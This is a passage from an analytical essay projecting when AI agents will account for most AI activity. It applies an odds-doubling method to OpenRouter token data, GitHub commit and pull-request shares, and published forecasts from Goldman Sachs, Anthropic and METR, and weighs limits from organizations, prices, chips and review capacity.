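Agents can also work unsupervised without a long horizon. On the general-purpose platform that Zheng and colleagues studied, the median automated task lasted under eight seconds. People leave agents alone with short, repetitive jobs because mistakes do little harm or because the system around the agent limits what it can do. Longer horizons let people leave agents alone with harder work too, but how often they do so will also depend on how easily they can check the result and undo a mistake.

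## How soon will agents account for most AI activity?

Agents already account for most of the tokens on OpenRouter, and by late 2026 they were probably starting about half of new pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) on GitHub. Most people will not be using agents until much later. Goldman Sachs' *AI Agents Forecast to Boost Tech Cash Flow as Usage Soars* (2026) forecasts that 12% of knowledge workers will use agents in 2030 and 37% in 2040. When agents will account for most AI activity depends on the unit of measurement, their starting share and the growth rate, which is by far the least certain of the three.

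### Projecting a share through its odds

Agents' share of AI activity cannot keep doubling, since five doublings of 5% would give 160%, but the ratio of agent activity to all other activity can. This ratio, called the odds, is 1 to 19 when the share is 5% and 1 to 1 when it is 50%. If agent and human activity each grow at a steady percentage rate, the odds do too, even though the share rises more and more slowly as it nears 100%.

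For a starting share *s* and odds that double every *D* days, the time until agents reach half is:

time to half = D × log₂((1 − s) / s)

On OpenRouter, the ratio of agent to non-agent activity rose from 1 to 5.2 in the 185 days to August 10, 2026, doubling about every 78 days. On a measure where agents account for 5% of activity, the ratio would have to rise 19-fold, or double 4.25 times, for agents to reach half. That would take 11 months at OpenRouter's pace, or more than four years if the ratio doubled once a year.

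With each doubling of the ratio of agent to non-agent activity, agents' share would rise from 5% to 10%, 17%, 30%, 46% and then 63%. At the router's pace, the rise from 17% to 63% would take under eight months.

The formula applies only if agents' share can eventually reach 100%, which is doubtful when the share is measured by number of users. Many chatbot users mainly want information or advice and may never need an agent. If only 60% of users would ever want one, a 5% share would need about 5.8 doublings to reach half, instead of 4.25. If fewer than 50% would, the share would never reach half.

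### Measures on which agents started lower

AI's share of public GitHub commits was close to the 5% example in early 2026. Conffab's *damn claude, that’s a lot of commits* (2026) puts Claude Code's share at 0.7% in the week of September 29, 2025, and 4.5% in the week of March 16, 2026. All AI coding tools together made roughly 5% of commits. Claude Code's odds had doubled about every 59 days, even faster than the odds on OpenRouter. If the odds for all AI tools kept doubling at that pace, AI would make half of public commits by late November 2026. If they doubled yearly, it would reach half in mid-2030.

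In February 2026, *Claude Code is the Inflection Point* (O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos, 2026) put Claude Code's share of public commits at 4% and forecast that it would exceed 20% of daily commits by the end of the year. To meet that forecast, the odds that a commit comes from Claude Code would have to double about every four months, half the pace in Conffab's figures.

More recent data covers GitHub, where agents wrote the first draft of 17% of pull requests in March 2026 and more than 40% in September, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). The odds that an agent drafted a given pull request therefore doubled about every 108 days. If that rate continued, agents' share passed half around mid-November.

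Agents started 110 million pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March. These figures imply that the number of other pull requests also grew, from about 90 million to as many as 165 million. People were proposing more code they wrote themselves, or more agent-written code that GitHub did not attribute to an agent. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026) also reports record numbers of commits and pushes (uploads of commits).

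In March, agents accounted for 17% of pull requests, but AI tools accounted for only about 5% of public commits. The two counts may cover different projects. Developers can also commit agent-written code under their own names, which would lower the commit share.

| Measure | Agents' share | Time to half if odds double every 78 days | Time to half if odds double yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on OpenAI's personal plans who used Codex, June 2026 | under 1% | over 17 months | over 6.6 years |
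| Public GitHub commits by AI coding tools, March 2026 | about 5% | 11 months | 4.2 years |
| Codex's share of output tokens on OpenAI's personal plans, June 2026 | 16.5% | 6 months | 2.3 years |
| GitHub pull requests that agents started, September 2026 | just over 40% | about 6 weeks | about 7 months |

The last two columns are illustrations, not forecasts of the pace of growth. Token growth is an especially poor guide to user growth, because one person can go from using one agent to using ten.

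### Why the router's growth will not simply continue

Growing 14-fold in 185 days is equivalent to about 180-fold in a year. Around June 2026, OpenRouter's chief operating officer estimated that the company handled about 1% of the world's AI model use. If its agentic traffic grew 180-fold a year while world traffic grew sevenfold, agents on OpenRouter would use more tokens than the whole world within about a year and a half, which is impossible.

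Part of the growth comes from agents rereading cached text, but even the uncached text that models processed for agents grew at a rate of roughly 26- to 100-fold a year, far faster than the world's computing capacity. The difference must come largely from customers moving to the router, the use of smaller models, and agents taking over capacity from other uses, none of which can continue indefinitely.

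The odds are less sensitive to a router's own growth, because new customers can bring both chats and agents, though they still rise if those customers mostly run agents. Caching also affects the odds. If the mix of text in chats stayed the same, the odds for freshly processed text doubled about every three to six months, rather than every 78 days. At that rate, a measure that started at 5% would take 13 to 27 months to reach 50%.

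The router's odds may already be growing more slowly. They rose from 5.2 in August to about 7 in the last week of September, which implies a doubling time of about 110 days. That estimate is rough because the September figure is rounded and summer holidays may have inflated the August one.

### What published projections assume

Goldman Sachs forecasts that world token use will grow 24-fold between 2026 and 2030, to 120 quadrillion tokens a month. Its analysts simulated agents doing common tasks, such as booking travel and handling call-center calls, and counted the tokens used. The forecast depends on how closely those tasks resemble what people actually delegate to agents, and on the bank's assumptions about how many people will do so.

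Agents' share of AI activity in this forecast differs greatly depending on whether it is measured in tokens (Kindig, 2026, *AI Token Demand is Shattering Forecasts*) or queries (Digital Citizen, *Goldman Sachs expects agentic AI to drive a huge jump*).

| Unit, Goldman Sachs' forecast for 2030 | Agents' share |
|---|---|
| Tokens | about 84% |
| AI queries | about 30% |
| Knowledge workers | 12% |

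Goldman Sachs expects agents to account for 84% of tokens worldwide by 2030, or about 5.2 times as many as all other uses combined. OpenRouter's traffic reached that ratio in August 2026. If the token and query figures cover the same traffic, an agentic query would use about 12 times as many tokens, on average, as a non-agentic one.

Forecast growth among knowledge workers is much slower. The share using agents rises from 12% to 37% in ten years, which means the odds double every 4.7 years. At that rate, half would be using agents in about 2044.

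Token use may already be ahead of Goldman Sachs' projection. Kindig puts the world total at about 11 quadrillion tokens a month in July 2026, roughly double the bank's estimate for the year. If the total then grew sevenfold a year, it would pass the bank's 2030 figure around October 2027. Kindig's article gives no clear source for the 11 quadrillion, which may not count the same traffic as the bank's estimate. Kindig also runs a stock-research firm that invests in AI companies.

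*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, uses the odds method directly. It estimates that in mid-2026 people used AI for 10% of the individual instances of tasks that AI can affect. It then assumes a share for the start of 2030 and draws a logistic curve between the two points, which is the curve a share follows when its odds grow at a constant rate.

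| Scenario | Share of instances done with AI, start of 2030 | Implied doubling time of the odds | Share of that AI use that is automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 20% | 3 years | 50% |
| Substantial | 40% | 16 months | 75% |
| Extreme | 60% | 11 months | 90% |

Even in the extreme scenario, the odds take about four times as long to double as they did on OpenRouter. The comparison is rough because the paper measures the use of any AI in work that AI could affect, while the OpenRouter odds compare agents with chat.

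The last column is closer to the agents' share of AI activity. Korinek and colleagues say that 50% automation describes today's chat use and 90% describes a world in which agents are the norm. But automation is not the same as agent use, so a scenario with 75% automation may not have an agent majority.

Agents could also account for most AI use while AI does a small part of all work. In the substantial scenario, AI performs 12% of all tasks, or about 19% of cognitive work, and three quarters of that is automated. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* describes this as a future in which AI can do half of all knowledge work but people still do most of it without AI. The researchers attach no probabilities to the scenarios. The median answers in their survey of 10,980 US adults came closest to the substantial scenario.

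Industry forecasts need particular care because companies often use them to justify investment. *The AI Journey*, by the market research firm GlobalData, projects that autonomous agents will generate most of enterprises' calls to hosted models. It converts a forecast of data center power into $5 trillion of spending between 2025 and 2030, then estimates how much demand would require that much capacity. This shows how much demand would be needed to make the planned data centers useful, but it is not independent evidence that the demand will appear. GlobalData acknowledges that less spending may be necessary if enterprises adopt agents slowly.

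Cisco's president, Jeetu Patel, has a similar interest, since Cisco sells networking equipment for data centers. In SiliconANGLE's *Tokenomics defines agentic AI economics* (2026), Patel says that less than 1% of the world uses agents and concludes that computing power will stay scarce for a long time. That figure is plausible, but his conclusion depends on most of the other 99% wanting agents.

### How earlier forecasts fared

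Forecasts of total token use have mostly been far too low. In 2023, the consulting firm Tirias Research expected annual output to reach 20 trillion tokens by the end of 2024. It later estimated the actual figure at 667 trillion. Dell once expected a quadrillion tokens by 2028 but had raised its forecast to 57 quadrillion by October 2025. Kindig's estimate for mid-2026 is equivalent to about 135 quadrillion a year.

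Kindig chose these examples to argue that analysts underestimate demand, so the examples are not a fair sample of forecasts. Token totals are also unusually easy to underestimate, because longer agent runs can raise them steeply even if the numbers of users and questions stay the same.

Short bursts of growth can mislead in the other direction, making forecasts too high. Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth in 2026, but its revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter. That means they roughly tripled in three months, and the next three quarters may not match that pace. Google's monthly tokens grew about 47-fold in the year to May 2025, then sevenfold in the year to May 2026. Anyone who had extended the first year's rate would have overestimated the May 2026 total by a factor of almost seven.

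In a January 14, 2026 forecast of AI capability, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, predicted that the longest 50% time horizon METR measured by the end of the year would be 24 hours. The 20th percentile was about 15 hours and the 80th about 40. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, but Cotra raised the estimate in case progress had sped up.

Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. Because the estimate was so uncertain, Cotra relied more on the model's results on the 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably.

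METR's November tests put the best models' time horizon at about 40 hours, near the top of Cotra's January range but well below the revised guess. The comparison isn't final, because the year is not over and METR has since changed its tasks, but so far the January forecast looks too low and the revised one too high. Cotra's forecasts for 2025 also missed in both directions, too high for most benchmark scores and much too low for AI companies' revenue.

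Expectations about autonomy have sometimes been too optimistic. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026), many people hoped that models trained to reason would learn to work independently with little extra effort. Progress was slower than that, and 80,000 Hours credits the later gains to training specifically on agent tasks. Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 may also prove too optimistic, though the deadline has not yet passed. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* made the prediction more precise and gave it about a 6% chance of coming true.

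The odds method would have forecast too high a figure for one of the series with the most data. In Anthropic's data on Claude chats, extending the rise in automation between January and August 2025 would have given about 52% in November, but the actual figure was 45%. Any two points fit a steady growth rate exactly, so they can't show whether a trend is about to reverse.

### Does capability or organization set the pace?

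People who expect very rapid adoption argue that better models will overcome most of the obstacles themselves. Cotra, for example, argues that agents that could reliably do 80-hour software tasks might be able to handle much larger projects, because a project that takes months usually consists of many shorter tasks. Some agents would plan and divide the work, others would complete the parts, and all would keep detailed records. A company could then delegate a project without first reorganizing its staff around agents.

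Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because people on a long project rely on an understanding of the whole that isn't in their records. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for agents might take two months. But agents are cheap and patient enough to do far more planning and documentation than human teams do, and Cotra thinks the approach could work for surprisingly many software projects.

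In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that the pace of human and organizational change will limit how fast AI has effects. For example, AI may find promising drugs much faster while clinical trials still take years. They don't treat such limits as permanent, and would like researchers to ask which parts of drug testing could safely become faster. They call the opposing view "technological determinism", but its supporters might not accept that label, since they can expect agents to remove many bottlenecks without thinking that society has no choice.

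Goldman Sachs also expects businesses to adopt agents slowly because a company has to test an agent, connect it to existing software, document it, and make sure it complies with regulations and stays within budget. The bank's analysts heard a similar account when they visited Silicon Valley in August 2026. In *硅谷调研后，高盛的总结*, a Chinese article about the visit, 李 reports that the main obstacle may now be control and responsibility for errors, and that most companies still have people supervise their agents.

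Companies are most likely to first automate work where the agent's authority has clear limits, someone can verify the result, and mistakes are reversible. Invoice processing meets all three conditions. An agent extracts and checks the details, a person reviews uncertain cases, and the accounting system can reverse a wrong entry. Wccftech's *Goldman Sachs Bets Big On Agentic AI Boom By 2040* reports the bank's view that fewer than a quarter of enterprises use agents, and that those companies have not yet moved to full autonomy.

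AI experts tend to project a faster spread of AI than economists do, according to Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model* (2026). Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark is somewhere in between. He expects AI to keep improving very quickly but to spread through the economy more slowly than most people assume, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). His caution is a little more credible because his company would benefit from faster adoption.

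The two sides disagree more about people and work than about tokens. A small group of heavy users can make agents account for most tokens while most organizations hardly change, as Goldman Sachs' forecast for 2030 illustrates. Kapoor and colleagues could therefore be right about the economy even if agents soon account for nearly all AI traffic.

Evidence from OpenAI's enterprise customers currently fits the organizational view better. Companies had access to the same products, yet the heaviest users pulled much further ahead of mid-ranked companies between January and June 2026. If the pace of adoption depended only on capability, mid-ranked companies should have kept up better. But early adopters pull ahead at the start of any rapid change, so five months of data isn't enough to tell whether the others will catch up. If use rose sharply among mid-ranked companies after a new model came out,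 with no change in how they organize their work, that would be good evidence for the capability view.

The dispute is also partly about capability. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's ability to do tasks with checkable answers and its ability to do open-ended ones, and they cite expert reviewers who rejected research papers that agents produced. If the gap closes, agents may need much less human judgment, and organizations would need to reorganize less.

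### Prices, chips, budgets and reviewers

Goldman Sachs estimates that new chips cut the cost of processing a token by 60% to 70% a year. If that continued for four years, the 2030 volume would cost only about a fifth to three fifths as much to process as the 2026 volume, despite being 24 times as large. Either the bank's demand forecast is cautious or the bank doesn't expect costs to keep falling so fast.

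Cheaper processing helps agents more than chat, because a chat message already costs very little. Business Today's *AI agents are coming for every day tasks* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects lower costs to make more complex uses affordable. The average coding session in Zhu and colleagues' data cost $9.70, and a 65% cut would bring that to about $3.40. But providers don't have to pass on their savings. According to the Danish site ugebrev.dk, Goldman's analysis found that prices for leading models had begun to stabilize, and in some cases to rise, while the cost of computing kept falling.

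Some agents also still cost more than people. In one Goldman Sachs simulation, a real-time voice agent cost more than a human answering the same call.

A fixed budget would limit token use to much slower growth than OpenRouter has had. If prices fell 60% to 70% a year, the same money would buy 2.5 to 3.3 times as many tokens as the year before. If token use grew 180-fold while prices fell 65%, spending would be about 63 times as high. Companies can stretch their budgets by sending simpler jobs to smaller models, and Patel says enterprises are under pressure to do so.

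Chip supply is a more immediate limit. In May 2026, Goldman Sachs expected a shortage to last another 12 to 18 months, until about May to November 2027, because building a chip factory can take three years and manufacturers had planned for chatbots. A shortage slows the growth of total AI use, but not necessarily of agents' share. If companies pay more for agent work than others will pay for chat, providers may give agents more of the available capacity. If providers ration tokens instead, agents would hit the limits first.

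Reviewers may be harder to add than chips. Spending ten minutes reviewing each of the 110 million pull requests that agents started in September would take about 18 million hours, or a month of full-time work for 115,000 people. Another sixfold increase in pull requests would require nearly 700,000 people. Automated checks can replace some of this work, and many pull requests are trivial or never get a review. According to EconoTimes, GitHub's users merged 1.3 billion pull requests in the year to September, an average of about 108 million a month from people and agents combined. Agents alone started slightly more than that in September, so unless merging has sped up greatly, many of their pull requests are still waiting for review or will never be merged.
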